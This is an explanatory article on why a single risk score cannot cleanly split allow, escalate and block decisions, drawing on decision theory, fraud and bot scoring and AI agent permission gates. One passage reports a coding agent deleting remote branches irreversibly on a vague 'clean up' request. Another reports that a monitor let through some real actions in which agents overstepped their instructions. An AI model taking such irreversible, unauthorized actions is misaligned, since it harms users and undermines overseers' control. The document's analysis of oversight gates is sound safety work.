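# Why one risk score cannot cleanly separate allow, block and escalate decisions

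## What does a three-way gate on a risk score do?

Many online services must decide within a fraction of a second whether to allow a request or action. A payment company decides whether to charge a card, and a website operator decides whether to serve a visitor that may be a program. A company that runs AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software) decides whether an agent may take its next step. A common design reduces each case to a single number, the *risk score*, and applies a fixed rule to it. A higher score should indicate more risk.

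A three-way *gate* is a rule that uses a risk score to allow a case, block it or *escalate* it, which means holding it until a person or a slower check makes a further decision. The action changes at two values on the scale, the lower *cut point* L and the upper cut point U. The gate allows a case when its score S is below L, blocks it when S is at or above U, and escalates it when S falls in the range between them, called the *review band*. With cut points of 40 and 80, the gate allows a case that scores 25, escalates one that scores 63 and blocks one that scores 90.

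### From an action to an outcome

Programmers keep code in a repository and work on parallel versions of it, called branches. Local branches exist only on one person's computer, while remote branches sit on a shared server where colleagues may depend on them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident, adapted from the company's internal log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete them. The deletion was irreversible, and the request was vague enough that the user may have meant only the local branches.

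Auto mode, Anthropic's gate for its coding agent Claude Code, would block this branch deletion. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Auto mode does not use a risk score. A language model processes the user's messages and the agent's commands and outputs yes or no, so any score for the deletion has to be hypothetical.

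A published formula can supply one. AEGIS is a design for controlling what AI agents may do, and Tannenbaum (2026), in *AEGIS Risk Scoring Algorithm*, computes its score by adding five numbers:

- the trustworthiness of the agent (0 to 20)
- the risk of the capability that it wants to use (0 to 25)
- the sensitivity of the resource (0 to 25)
- the environment (−10 to +15)
- the agent's history (−10 to +15)

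Suppose the formula adds 8 points for an established agent, 22 for the power to start a process, and 18 for a shared code repository (Tannenbaum lists no value for repositories, so the 18 is a guess). A production environment adds 10, off-hours add 5, and a neutral history adds nothing. The total is 63, which falls in the 61 to 80 range that AEGIS escalates. During business hours, the formula subtracts 5 points instead of adding 5, so the same deletion scores 53 and AEGIS lets it run under constraints such as a time limit.

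Now suppose the user had named six remote branches and asked the agent to delete exactly those. The agent, command, server and hour are the same, and none of the score's five terms covers what the user asked for, so the score is still 63. The authorized deletion gets the same score as the unauthorized one. *Overlap* means that, across many cases, legitimate and harmful ones have scores in some of the same range.

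### States and actions

A case is either legitimate or harmful, regardless of what the gate does. Harmful cases include actions that nobody authorized, even if the agent meant well. The gate can allow, block or escalate either kind of case, which gives six combinations.

| | Allow | Escalate | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate case** | Correct | Delay, and a reviewer's time | False block |
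| **Harmful case** | False allow | Held; the result depends on the reviewer | Correct |

A *false allow* is a harmful case that the gate lets through. The false-negative rate, P(S < L | harmful), is the share of harmful cases that are false allows. A *false block* is a legitimate case that the gate stops, and the false-positive rate, P(S ≥ U | legitimate), is the share of legitimate cases that are false blocks. Anthropic reports both rates for auto mode. The gate blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents, and it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The two rates have different denominators, and the second is much less reliable because one more miss among the 52 actions would raise it by almost two percentage points.

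The table has two rows but three columns, which leaves room for two views of what escalation is for. In the first view, every case is either legitimate or harmful, and the gate escalates when the score leaves too much doubt about which. Stripe, a payment company, treats its middle band this way. Its *Risk setting and risk controls* says an elevated score "doesn't mean the payment is fraudulent" and suggests a review or additional checks.

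But escalation can also be right for a third kind of case, one that needs a person's judgement however much is known about it. Tannenbaum (2026), in *AEGIS Risk Scoring Model*, describes the escalate band as "Significant risk requiring oversight", which seems closer to this third kind. The branch deletion could be escalated for either reason. If the doubt is about what the user meant, one question to the user removes it. A company could also require a second signature for every deletion on its shared server, including those the user spelled out in full. The default rules of auto mode tend to sort actions by type. In the copy that the developer Simon Willison posted on his weblog, "deleting remote branches" is listed under "soft_deny" with other destructive commands, and the list gives no amount of risk for it.

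Whether one score can cleanly separate the three decisions depends on what the gate's designers mean by escalation. If escalation means doubt about whether to allow or block a case, the score has only two classes to separate, and the review band covers the cases it separates badly. If escalated cases are a third class, the score also has to place that class between the other two. But a case can need a person's judgement for reasons unrelated to being moderately risky.

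### Published bands

AEGIS is one of several systems with published bands. KYA (Know Your Agents), an open-source package, scores whole agents instead of single actions and divides its scale into four buckets (Quadri, 2026, *KYA*). Stripe's fraud product, Radar, scores payments from 0 to 99, with default cut points at 65 and 75 (*Transaction risk prevention*). MaxMind, which sells a competing fraud score called minFraud, gives an example of basic automation in *Set thresholds for risk scores*.

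| System | Bands and what happens in them | Error rates given with the bands |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (0–100) | 0–30 allow; 31–60 constrain; 61–80 escalate; 81–100 deny | None |
| KYA (0–100) | 0–29 may run unattended in a sandbox; 30–59 standard monitoring; 60–84 elevated review; 85–100 explicit approval | None |
| Stripe Radar (0–99) | below 65 allow; 65–74 allow, with review on some plans; 75 and above block | None |
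| minFraud (0.01–99) | 5 or lower accept; in between, manual review; 50 and above reject | None |

Bot detection follows the same pattern, though higher scores often mean lower risk. In Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a score of 1 means a request almost certainly came from a program, and 99 means it almost certainly came from a human. Customers write rules that block, challenge or allow requests by score. Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* uses a scale from 0.0 to 1.0 with a default threshold of 0.5, and recommends that sites ask for a second proof of identity when a login scores low. Neither company publishes error rates alongside these scores.

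Systems treat scores in the middle of the scale differently. In one of Tannenbaum's examples, a request that scores 75 goes to a security team, and AEGIS denies it if nobody answers within 300 seconds, so an unanswered escalation becomes a block. According to Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*, payments marked for review "continue to the authorization process", so the charge can succeed before anyone looks at it. That is closer to allowing a payment and checking it afterwards than to holding it. KYA asks for a person's approval at the top of its scale, where AEGIS and Stripe would refuse.

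The missing error rates matter more for AEGIS and KYA, because people chose the points in their formulas by hand. Quadri based KYA's default weights on governance literature, internal attack exercises and expert judgement, and calls calibration against real data the most important future work. KYA detected 89% of 1,200 simulated attacks, but that figure is for the whole system and doesn't include a false-block rate for any bucket. Tannenbaum asks operators to calibrate AEGIS periodically against incidents. Tannenbaum also lists tests for a healthy model, but one of them only checks that every threshold switches the action where it should, which a score unrelated to harm would pass.

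Small choices in such formulas can change the outcome. In one worked example, Tannenbaum gives an attempt to read a Linux system's password data file a score of 75, including 20 points for the capability and 8 for minor past violations. But his tables assign 5 to 10 points to reading a file and 5 to minor violations. With those values the request scores between 57 and 62, so it could be either constrained or escalated. In KYA, Quadri switched on a multiplier for agents that execute code on user input, which raised one test agent's score from 63 to 94 and moved it from elevated review to explicit approval. The multiplier may well be justified, but nobody can tell without error rates.

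Stripe is in a better position because it trains its scoring model on payments whose outcomes it later sees. It also alters the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure false positives and the share of fraud caught, but it does not publish the results by score band. It is also replacing the default rule that blocks payments on this one score with separate models for separate outcomes. For a different product, which scores purchases on cards that Stripe's customers issue, Stripe published rough figures on a page it now marks as deprecated. Even the setting that favours fraud prevention caught only 25–30% of all fraud, and 10–15% of the charges it flagged were fraudulent. The setting that favours approvals caught 10–15% of all fraud, and 25–30% of the charges it flagged were fraudulent.

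### AUC, base rate and calibration

Vendors and researchers who report a score's quality often give its *AUC* (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. For example, if three legitimate cases score 10, 30 and 60 and two harmful cases score 50 and 90, there are six pairs of one harmful and one legitimate case. The harmful case scores higher in every pair except 50 and 60, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Ranking cases at random would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and ranking every harmful case above every legitimate one would give 1. The calculation doesn't use cut points, so the AUC alone does not show how many false allows and false blocks a particular gate produces.

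The AUC also does not depend on the *base rate*, the share of harmful cases in the traffic that the gate sees, but the base rate strongly affects what share of blocks are correct. In Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineering article from about 2023, fraud makes up roughly 1 in 1,000 payments and Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. A million payments then contain 1,000 frauds and 999,000 legitimate payments, of which Radar blocks 999. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of its blocks would hit honest customers. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* uses a hypothetical system with the same base rate that wrongly blocks 1.0% of legitimate payments. That system would wrongly block 9,990 payments per million, so at most about one in eleven of its blocks would be correct.

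A risk score is *calibrated* if its values match how often harm occurs, so that 20% of the cases it scores at 20% turn out to be harmful. MaxMind's *Overall risk score* states that a transaction scoring 20 has a 20% chance of being fraudulent, but MaxMind gives no figures that would confirm this. If the score is calibrated, half of the orders that score 50 are legitimate, yet MaxMind's example starts rejecting orders automatically at that score. According to MaxMind's own distribution of scores, about 3% of transactions reach 50 and about 1% reach 95, which leaves about 20 in every 1,000 between those values. Even with a calibrated score, the gate would reject between 1 and 10 legitimate orders among those 20.

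### What clean separation would require

In the five-case example, no single cut point gets every case right. A gate that blocks from 50 up stops the legitimate case at 60, and a gate that blocks only from 61 up lets through the harmful case at 50. With two cut points, at 50 and 61, the gate sends both cases to review and decides the other three correctly. A reviewer then has to tell the two apart without help from the score, because it ranks the legitimate case as riskier than the harmful one.

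A score separates legitimate from harmful cases cleanly only if every legitimate case scores below every harmful one, which means an AUC of exactly 1. A single cut point between the two groups would then be enough, and a review band for uncertain cases would be empty. If escalation is meant for a third kind of case, those cases must all score between the other two groups, with no overlap.

Cloudflare claims this kind of separation for part of its bot detection. It describes its fixed rules for predictable bot behaviour as having "no overlap with human traffic", but makes no such claim for the machine-learning score that covers most requests. When its engineers have identified some automated traffic but are still assessing how far it overlaps with human visitors, Cloudflare occasionally gives that traffic a score of 29, the last value before the band it labels "likely human".

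## How much error does overlap force, and where should the two cut points go?

Few scores reach an AUC of 1. For the rest, the size of the overlap sets a minimum on the errors of any gate that can only allow or block. A gate that can also escalate may go below that minimum, but escalating creates work for reviewers.

The calculations below all use one example. A gate handles 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are harmful, so the base rate is 1%. Scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for the 99,000 legitimate cases and a mean of 2 for the harmful ones, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is about 0.92. Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below x, so Φ(−1) is about 0.159.

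### The least error at a single cut point

Suppose the gate allows every case that scores below a single cut point c and blocks the rest. Its false-negative rate is Φ(c − 2) and its false-positive rate is Φ(−c).

| Cut point | Harmful cases allowed (of 1,000) | Legitimate cases blocked (of 99,000) | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 49,500 | 52% |
| 1 | 159 | 15,707 | 32% |
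| 2 | 500 | 2,252 | 52% |
| 3 | 841 | 134 | 84% |

Moving the cut point lowers one error rate and raises the other. Their sum is lowest at a cut point of 1, where the two curves cross, and even there it is 2Φ(−1), or about 32%.

The reason is simple. Write f₀(s) for the height of the legitimate curve at score s, and f₁(s) for the height of the harmful one. If the gate allows cases at that score, it adds f₁(s) to its false-negative rate. If it blocks them, it adds f₀(s) to its false-positive rate. It has to do one or the other, so at every score it pays at least the smaller of the two heights. Adding these up over the whole scale gives

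false-negative rate + false-positive rate ≥ ∫ min(f₀(s), f₁(s)) ds.

The right-hand side is the area that lies under both curves, which measures their overlap. The argument doesn't require bell curves or a single cut point. For example, the same minimum applies to a rule that blocks scores from 1 to 2 and allows scores from 2 to 3.

Statisticians often state this bound using the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of outcomes under two distributions. The overlap equals one minus that distance. In the example, the difference is largest for scores above 1, which include 84.1% of the harmful cases and 15.9% of the legitimate ones. The distance is therefore about 68%, so the overlap is again about 32%.

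*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) derives the minimum error rate another way, starting from the *posterior probability* p, the probability that a case is harmful given everything observed about it. Allowing the case is wrong with probability p and blocking it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the better choice is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). The minimum error rate is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over all cases. If half of all cases were harmful, this would be half the overlap, or about 16% in the example.

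More training data may not help. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, lists overlapping classes among the situations in which extra data does not make a model more accurate. When classes overlap, the same observed features sometimes go with one outcome and sometimes with the other, possibly because the features that would distinguish the outcomes are missing. For instance, a model that lacked the user's request could not tell the authorized branch deletion from the unauthorized one, however many past deletions it was trained on. The survey distinguishes overlap from the problem of a model that is too simple for its task, such as a straight line fitted to a curved boundary. More data does not fix that problem either, but a more flexible model can.

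A three-way gate can bring the sum of its two error rates below the 32% overlap, but only if it escalates enough cases. If the operator blocked every escalated case, the result would be a two-way gate, whose error rates must add up to at least 32%. Blocking those cases adds errors only among the legitimate ones, so the share of legitimate cases escalated must be at least 32% minus the sum of the three-way gate's error rates. The same minimum holds for harmful cases, because the operator could instead allow every escalated case. A gate whose error rates add up to 10% must therefore escalate at least 22% of legitimate cases and at least 22% of harmful ones.

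### Cut points from costs

Minimizing errors is a poor goal when harm is rare, because it gives a missed attack and a delayed customer equal weight. In the example, a two-way gate makes the fewest errors if it blocks cases that are more likely harmful than not, which puts the cut point at about 3.30. It then lets through 903 harmful cases and blocks 48 legitimate ones. That is 951 errors, only slightly fewer than the 1,000 that would result from having no gate.

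Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters when their decisions have unequal consequences. Worn type and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, and Chow chose the machine's decisions to minimize expected loss, using weights fixed in advance for the consequences of each decision. The machine could also "reject" a character, which in this literature means withholding a decision and passing the case on for a rescan or manual inspection. A rejected case is therefore escalated, not blocked.

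The same reasoning gives the cut points of a three-way gate. Let a false allow cost a, a false block cost b and a review cost r, and suppose that the reviewer always decides correctly. For a case with posterior probability p, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | a × p |
| Block | b × (1 − p) |
| Escalate | r |

Allowing has a lower expected loss than escalating when p is below r/a, and blocking does when p is above 1 − r/b. Escalating is the best action only between these two values, so the review band exists only if r/a is smaller than 1 − r/b, which is equivalent to r being below ab/(a + b). If the loss from a review is greater than that, the gate should never escalate, however doubtful the case.

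Suppose a false allow costs 100, a false block costs 5 and a review costs 1. The gate should allow a case when its posterior is below 1% and block it when its posterior is above 80%. To turn these probabilities into scores, one needs the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the score is if the case is harmful than if it is legitimate. In the example the likelihood ratio at score s is e^(2s − 2). Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior odds of harm, which are 1 to 99:

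posterior odds = (1/99) × e^(2s − 2).

The lower cut point is a score of 1, where the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior is still the base rate of 1%. The upper cut point is where the posterior reaches 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 396 and a score of 3.99.

With these cut points, the gate escalates about 16,500 cases, of which 818, or 5%, are harmful. It lets through 159 harmful cases, and it blocks 23 harmful cases and about 3 legitimate ones. The total cost is about 32,400, almost all of it from false allows (15,900) and reviews (16,500). The best two-way gate, with its cut point at 1.80, lets through 421 harmful cases and blocks about 3,560 legitimate ones, for a total cost of about 59,900.

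Escalation cuts the cost by nearly half, but reviewers catch almost all of the harmful cases that are stopped. The gate itself blocks only 2% of harmful cases, and reviewers must check about 20 cases to find one that is harmful. The 32,400 figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers never make mistakes.

The review band also depends on the cost of a review, and it disappears when that cost exceeds 500/105, or about 4.76. At a cost of 4, the band narrows to scores between 1.71 and 2.60, and the total cost is about 57,700, less than 4% below the total without reviewers.

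We can also use the formulas to calculate the error costs at which a published pair of cut points would be optimal. If MaxMind's score is calibrated and reviewers are always right, its example cut points of 5 and 50 are optimal when a missed fraud costs as much as 20 reviews and a lost honest order costs as much as two reviews. A shop with large margins and cheap reviewers should probably set the upper cut point higher.

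Under the cost rule, the cut points also depend on the base rate. If harmful cases rose from 1% to 10% of traffic, with both curves unchanged, the same posteriors of 1% and 80% would correspond to scores of −0.20 and 2.79, so both cut points would drop by 1.2. An operator who sets the cut points in a quiet month and doesn't change them will have the wrong ones during an attack, even if the scoring model works as well as before.

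### How many errors a review removes

Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970; reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977), assigns the same cost to every error. Its rule is to escalate a case when the largest class posterior is below 1 − t, where t is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, assuming a correct decision costs nothing. With two classes, this means escalating when p lies between t and 1 − t.

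The main result concerns the exchange rate between errors and reviews. When the threshold t falls slightly, the extra cases that go to review are those whose error probability was just about t. Each extra review therefore removes t errors on average. In Chow's notation, with E for the error rate and R for the share of cases escalated,

dE/dR = −t.

With two classes, t is only useful up to ½, because the better decision is wrong at most half the time. Removing one error at the gate therefore takes at least two reviews, even when the most doubtful cases are reviewed first. Each further error takes more reviews to remove than the one before it.

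Chow's 1970 paper plots an example with normal distributions at the separation of 2 used here, though with equally common classes. Its formulas give an error rate of 15.9% without review, 7.7% with 20% of cases escalated, and 1.8% with 52% escalated. Escalating the first 20% of cases removes about 8 percentage points of error, while escalating the next 32% removes only about 6.

Chow also works out a case in which scores in the middle of the scale give no information about the class. One class has scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the other from ½ to 1½. Between ½ and 1 the posterior is always ½, so no cut point in that range is better than another. A gate that always decides is wrong in a quarter of all cases. A gate that escalates the whole shared range makes no errors but sends half of all cases to review. Chow notes that choosing at random which cases in the range to escalate can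 produce any result in between, but this only limits how many cases go to review.

Assigning the same loss to every error suits character recognition, where mistaking an 8 for a 3 is about as bad as the reverse, but it suits a gate on rare harm much less well. If the loss from every error were ten times the loss from a review, Chow's rule would escalate only about 1,800 of the 100,000 cases in the running example and let through 579 of the 1,000 harmful ones. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (Sousa and Cardoso, 2018) starts from a table in which each class can have its own losses, then simplifies it to one loss for errors and one for reviews, but most access gates need the separate losses for each class.

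Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the posteriors alone, without identifying individual errors, because each posterior is the chance of an error. An operator could therefore add up the posteriors of all the allowed cases to estimate how many harmful ones got through, which could avoid a good deal of labelling. In the example with cut points at 1.0 and 3.99, the 83,452 allowed cases have an average posterior of about 0.19%, which gives the 159 false allows. The method fails if the posteriors are wrong, and it cannot detect that they are.

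### Cut points from error limits

Many organizations cannot put a price on a false allow. They may find it easier to set a limit, such as letting through no more than 1% of harmful cases. In *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), Fellegi and Sunter derived two cut points from limits of this kind to decide which records in two files referred to the same person.

Fellegi and Sunter's rule labels each pair of records a "link" if they belong together, a "non-link" if they do not, or a "possible link" if a clerk must decide. For a gate, these labels correspond to block, allow and escalate. The statistician limits the share of unmatched pairs that the rule labels links and the share of matched pairs that it labels non-links. The best rule within both limits sends the fewest pairs to a clerk, because Fellegi and Sunter expected manual work to be expensive.

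They construct the best rule by sorting. Comparing two records produces a pattern, such as "same surname, different street". For every possible pattern they compute the ratio m/u, where m is the probability of the pattern if the records match and u is its probability if they do not. This is a likelihood ratio. They sort the patterns from the highest ratio to the lowest and then work inwards from both ends:

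1. From the top, the rule links patterns until the wrong links reach their limit.
2. From the bottom, it declares non-links until the missed matches reach their limit.
3. Everything left in the middle goes to a clerk.

When the error limit is reached partway through the cases that share a pattern, the rule decides those cases at random so that the error rate meets the limit exactly. A gate on a coarse score would have the same problem, because many cases share each score.

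Suppose the gate in the example is allowed to let through 1% of harmful cases and block 0.1% of legitimate ones. The lower cut point is then −0.33, the score below which 1% of harmful cases fall. The upper cut point is 3.09, the score that 0.1% of legitimate cases exceed. About 63% of the legitimate cases and 85% of the harmful ones fall between the two, so the gate escalates about 62,900 of its 100,000 cases. Even with an AUC of 0.92, these seemingly moderate limits would make most honest users wait for a reviewer.

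| Gate | Cut points | Harmful cases allowed | Legitimate cases blocked | Cases escalated | Total cost at 100, 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best two-way gate | 1.80 | 421 | 3,560 | 0 | 59,900 |
| Three-way gate from costs | 1.00 and 3.99 | 159 | 3 | 16,500 | 32,400 |
| Three-way gate from error limits | −0.33 and 3.09 | 10 | 99 | 62,900 | 64,400 |

At the costs assumed earlier, the gate built from error limits is more expensive than the best gate with no reviewers. Its cut points would be right only at very different costs. The lower one requires a false allow to cost as much as about 1,400 reviews, and the upper one requires a false block to cost as much as about 1.7 reviews. Setting error limits implies costs like these, even if nobody has worked them out. Fellegi and Sunter recognized this and proposed choosing the limits by minimizing expected loss. Verykios, Elmagarmid and Moustakides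 (2001), in *Cost Optimal Record/Entity Matching*, later built a model of record linkage around cost from the start.

One practical advantage of error limits is that an operator can use them without knowing how common attacks are. The cost rule requires that base rate. Each error limit is a share of a single class, so the cut points stay the same when the base rate changes. The number of cases that reach reviewers would still change, as would the share of them that are harmful.

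Limits can also be too loose. If they allowed the gate to let through 20% of harmful cases and block 20% of legitimate ones, a single cut point at 1 would keep both error rates below their limits and leave no cases to review. Fellegi and Sunter call such pairs of limits inadmissible and advise tightening them.

### When two cut points on one score are the best rule

No other rule, however complicated, can do better than two well-placed cut points on one score if four conditions hold:

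- Every case is in one of two true states, legitimate or harmful.
- The score rises with the posterior probability of harm, given everything observed about the case.
- A false allow costs the same in every case, and so does a false block.
- A review costs the same in every case, and the reviewer is equally good at all of them.

The explanation rests on the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. For a two-way gate, the lemma implies that blocking the cases with the highest likelihood ratios catches at least as many harmful cases as any other rule that blocks no larger a share of legitimate cases.

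Blocking the cases at score s adds f₀(s) to the false-block rate and f₁(s) to the share of harmful cases caught. The likelihood ratio f₁(s)/f₀(s) is therefore the gain in harmful cases caught per unit of false-block rate. The rule that catches the most harmful cases within a fixed limit on false blocks starts with the scores that have the highest ratio and works down until it reaches the limit. Any other rule with the same false-block rate must skip some cases with a higher ratio and block some with a lower one, so it catches fewer harmful cases.

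To prove this, let A be the set of cases with a likelihood ratio of at least k, and let A′ be any other set that contains no larger share of the legitimate cases. The difference f₁ − k·f₀ is at least zero inside A and negative outside it. Moving from A′ to A therefore adds only cases where the difference is at least zero and drops only cases where it is negative, so its total over A is at least as large as its total over A′. Since A contains at least as large a share of the legitimate cases as A′, it must also contain at least as large a share of the harmful ones.

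A three-way gate applies the lemma twice. Blocking from the top of the scale catches as many harmful cases as the limit on false blocks permits, and allowing from the bottom clears as many legitimate cases as the limit on false allows permits. This leaves as few cases of each class as possible in the middle to escalate. Fellegi and Sunter prove the result for each class separately, so it does not depend on the base rate.

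The cost rule leads to the same shape. As the posterior rises, the expected cost of allowing rises in a straight line, the cost of blocking falls in a straight line, and the cost of a review stays flat. The best action has the lowest expected cost, and each straight line can be lowest over only one continuous range. This gives one range for allowing, then one for escalating, then one for blocking. The order holds even if reviewers miss a fixed share of harmful cases and wrongly block a fixed share of legitimate ones. The review line then tilts but stays straight, and the cut points move. If the reviewers' accuracy or the cost of an error varies among cases with the same score, no single pair of cut points suits all of them.

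Under the second condition, the score must rise with the posterior but need not equal it. Any score that ranks cases in the same order supports the same decisions. For example, squaring a score that runs from 0 to 99 changes no decisions if the cut points are squared too. Calibration matters when an operator wants to use r/a directly as a cut point, but less so when the operator can find the best cut points by trial on labelled cases.

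Sousa and Cardoso point out that estimating the posterior is harder than telling two classes apart, and errors in the estimate affect Chow's rule. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera and colleagues show that the rule doesn't give the best trade-off between errors and reviews when the estimated posteriors are inaccurate. They propose a separate threshold for each class and report better results on satellite and other remote-sensing images. With two classes, this means a lower and an upper cut point that the operator can adjust independently, which a three-way gate already has. Adjusting them can correct a score that is consistently too high or too low, but not one that puts cases in the wrong order.

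An alternative that avoids posteriors is to train two classifiers, one that rarely allows a harmful case and one that rarely blocks a legitimate one, and to escalate when they disagree. Sousa and Cardoso warn that the boundaries of two independent classifiers can cross. In some region, the first classifier would then allow a case that the second would block, and the gate would have no sensible action to take. A single score has the advantage that its two cut points cannot cross in this way.

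Fellegi and Sunter's method meets the second condition for scores that add up points. Each feature of a case adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Suppose 20% of harmful cases and 2% of legitimate ones involve a newly created account. A new account then adds ln(0.20/0.02), or 2.3 points, and an old one adds ln(0.80/0.98), or −0.2. In record linkage, the same formula gives more weight to agreement on a rare surname than on a common one, because two strangers seldom share a rare name. The total rises with the posterior if the features are independent of each other within each class. Fellegi and Sunter acknowledge that the weights lose their meaning as probabilities when the features are not independent, though they expected record linkage to be fairly robust to this.

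By this recipe, the 10 points that AEGIS puts between business hours and off-hours are right only if harmful actions are more likely than legitimate ones to happen off-hours, by a factor that matches the size of the other terms. If agents routinely work through the night, the term should be close to zero. Adding the 10 points anyway would push some legitimate cases above harmful ones and increase the overlap.

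A gate can meet all four conditions and still make many errors. The gate with cut points at 1.0 and 3.99 is the cheapest possible rule based on its score, yet it lets through 159 of 1,000 harmful cases. Moving the lower cut point down would catch some of them, but more than 99 of every 100 additional reviews would go to legitimate cases, and at these prices the extra reviews would cost more than they save.

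### Escalating to gather more evidence

So far, we have treated review as a single, final step. Escalation can also mean collecting another piece of evidence and then choosing among the same three actions again. Abraham Wald analysed this version in the 1940s with his *sequential probability ratio test*, which he developed for factory quality control, where an inspector tests items from a batch one at a time and wants to stop as early as possible.

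The test keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratios. The inspector rejects the batch if the total reaches an upper boundary, accepts it if the total reaches a lower one, and otherwise tests another item. If the inspector will tolerate a false-positive rate of α and a false-negative rate of β, the upper boundary is approximately ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower one is approximately ln(β/(1 − α)). Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whether the batch is good or bad.

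Suppose the gate in the example could obtain fresh scores for the same case, each drawn independently from the same two curves. With the earlier limits of 1% for false allows and 0.1% for false blocks, the boundaries for the running total are −4.6 and 6.9. By Wald's approximation, a legitimate case needs 2.3 scores on average and a harmful one needs 3.4. The true averages are somewhat higher because the total usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. A gate that collected the same number of scores for every case would need 8 per case to meet both limits. With one score per case, as calculated above, the same limits leave about 63% of legitimate cases undecided.

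Repeated evidence shrinks the overlap quickly. Hellman and Raviv show that with n independent observations, the lowest possible error rate is at most a constant times rⁿ, where r is a number below 1. In the example, r is about 0.61, and the overlap is 32% with one score, 16% with two, 8% with three and less than 5% with four.

All of this requires each new observation to be independent of the earlier ones once the true state is fixed. Running the same model on the same request again doesn't meet this requirement, because the model would repeat any mistake it made the first time. For the branch deletion, new evidence could come from the user's answer, but not from a second score computed from the same inputs.

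## When does one number leave out what the decision needs?

The errors counted so far come from overlap between two classes, under conditions where no rule can beat two well-placed cut points. When those conditions fail, two cases with the same score may need different actions, and a gate that uses only the score will get at least one of them wrong wherever the cut points are placed.

### Three true states

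Suppose that legitimate cases, harmful cases and cases that need a person's judgement each make up a third of the traffic, and that the gate should escalate every case that needs judgement. Each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 0 for legitimate cases, 1 for those that need judgement and 2 for harmful ones. The AUC between legitimate and harmful cases is about 0.92, as in the earlier example.

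If every mistake costs the same, the best cut points are 0.5 and 1.5, halfway between neighbouring means.

| True state | Allowed | Escalated | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| Needs judgement | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Harmful | 7% | 24% | 69% |

The gate handles 59% of all cases correctly, and it does worst on those that need judgement. A legitimate case is mishandled only if its score is too high, and a harmful one only if its score is too low. A case that needs judgement can be mishandled either way, so the error rate for these cases is 62%, twice the 31% for the others. The gate escalates 38% of the cases that need judgement, while escalating the same number of cases at random would catch 29%. Fewer than half of the cases that reach reviewers need judgement.

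A wider review band would escalate more of the cases that need judgement, but also more of the legitimate and harmful ones. To escalate 90% of the cases that need judgement, the gate would need cut points at about −0.64 and 2.64. It would then allow only 26% of legitimate cases and block only 26% of harmful ones. Cut points halfway between the means would reach 90% only if neighbouring means were 3.3 standard deviations apart. The AUC between neighbouring classes would then be 0.99, compared with 0.76 in the example.

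Even so, no other rule based on this score would get more than 59% right. Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, studied distributions in which the likelihood ratio between any two states changes in only one direction as the observation increases. The three curves in the example have this property. Both ratios between neighbouring curves rise with the score s, since the ratio of needs-judgement to legitimate is e^(s − 0.5) and the ratio of harmful to needs-judgement is e^(s − 1.5).

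Under this condition, and with suitable losses, Karlin and Rubin showed that some rule that cuts the scale into consecutive ranges does at least as well in every state as any given rule for choosing among a finite number of actions. The losses are suitable if the states and actions can be ordered so that once a stricter action is better than a milder one, it remains better in every worse state. Cut points therefore make sense if "needs judgement" means "moderately risky".

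### States without an order

Suppose a company screens its outgoing payments, which fall into three equally common classes: fraudulent payments, honest payments that commit so much money that a director must sign them, and other honest payments. The company measures signs of fraud as x and the size of the financial commitment as y. Both measures have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent within each class.

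| Payment | Average x | Average y | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| Needs a signature | 0 | 3 | Escalate |
| Fraudulent | 3 | 0 | Block |

Payments that need a signature have the same scores as ordinary payments if the company scores by x alone, and the same scores as fraudulent ones if it scores by x + y. Scoring by x + y/2 puts them midway between the two. With the best cut points, the gate then correctly treats 75% of ordinary payments, 50% of those that need a signature and 75% of fraudulent ones.

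A rule that uses the two measures separately does much better. It allows a payment if both x and y are below 1.5. Otherwise, it blocks the payment if x is larger and requires a signature if y is larger. The rule handles 87% of ordinary payments correctly, and 93% of each of the other two classes.

The payments illustrate a general result. According to *Ideal observers and optimal ROC hypersurfaces in N-class classification* (Edwards, Metz and Kupinski, 2004), the best possible decisions among N classes use N − 1 likelihood ratios. Two classes need one ratio, so one score can be enough, but three classes generally need two ratios. For the payments, one ratio compares fraud with ordinary payments and equals e^(3x − 4.5). The other compares payments that need a signature with ordinary ones and equals e^(3y − 4.5).

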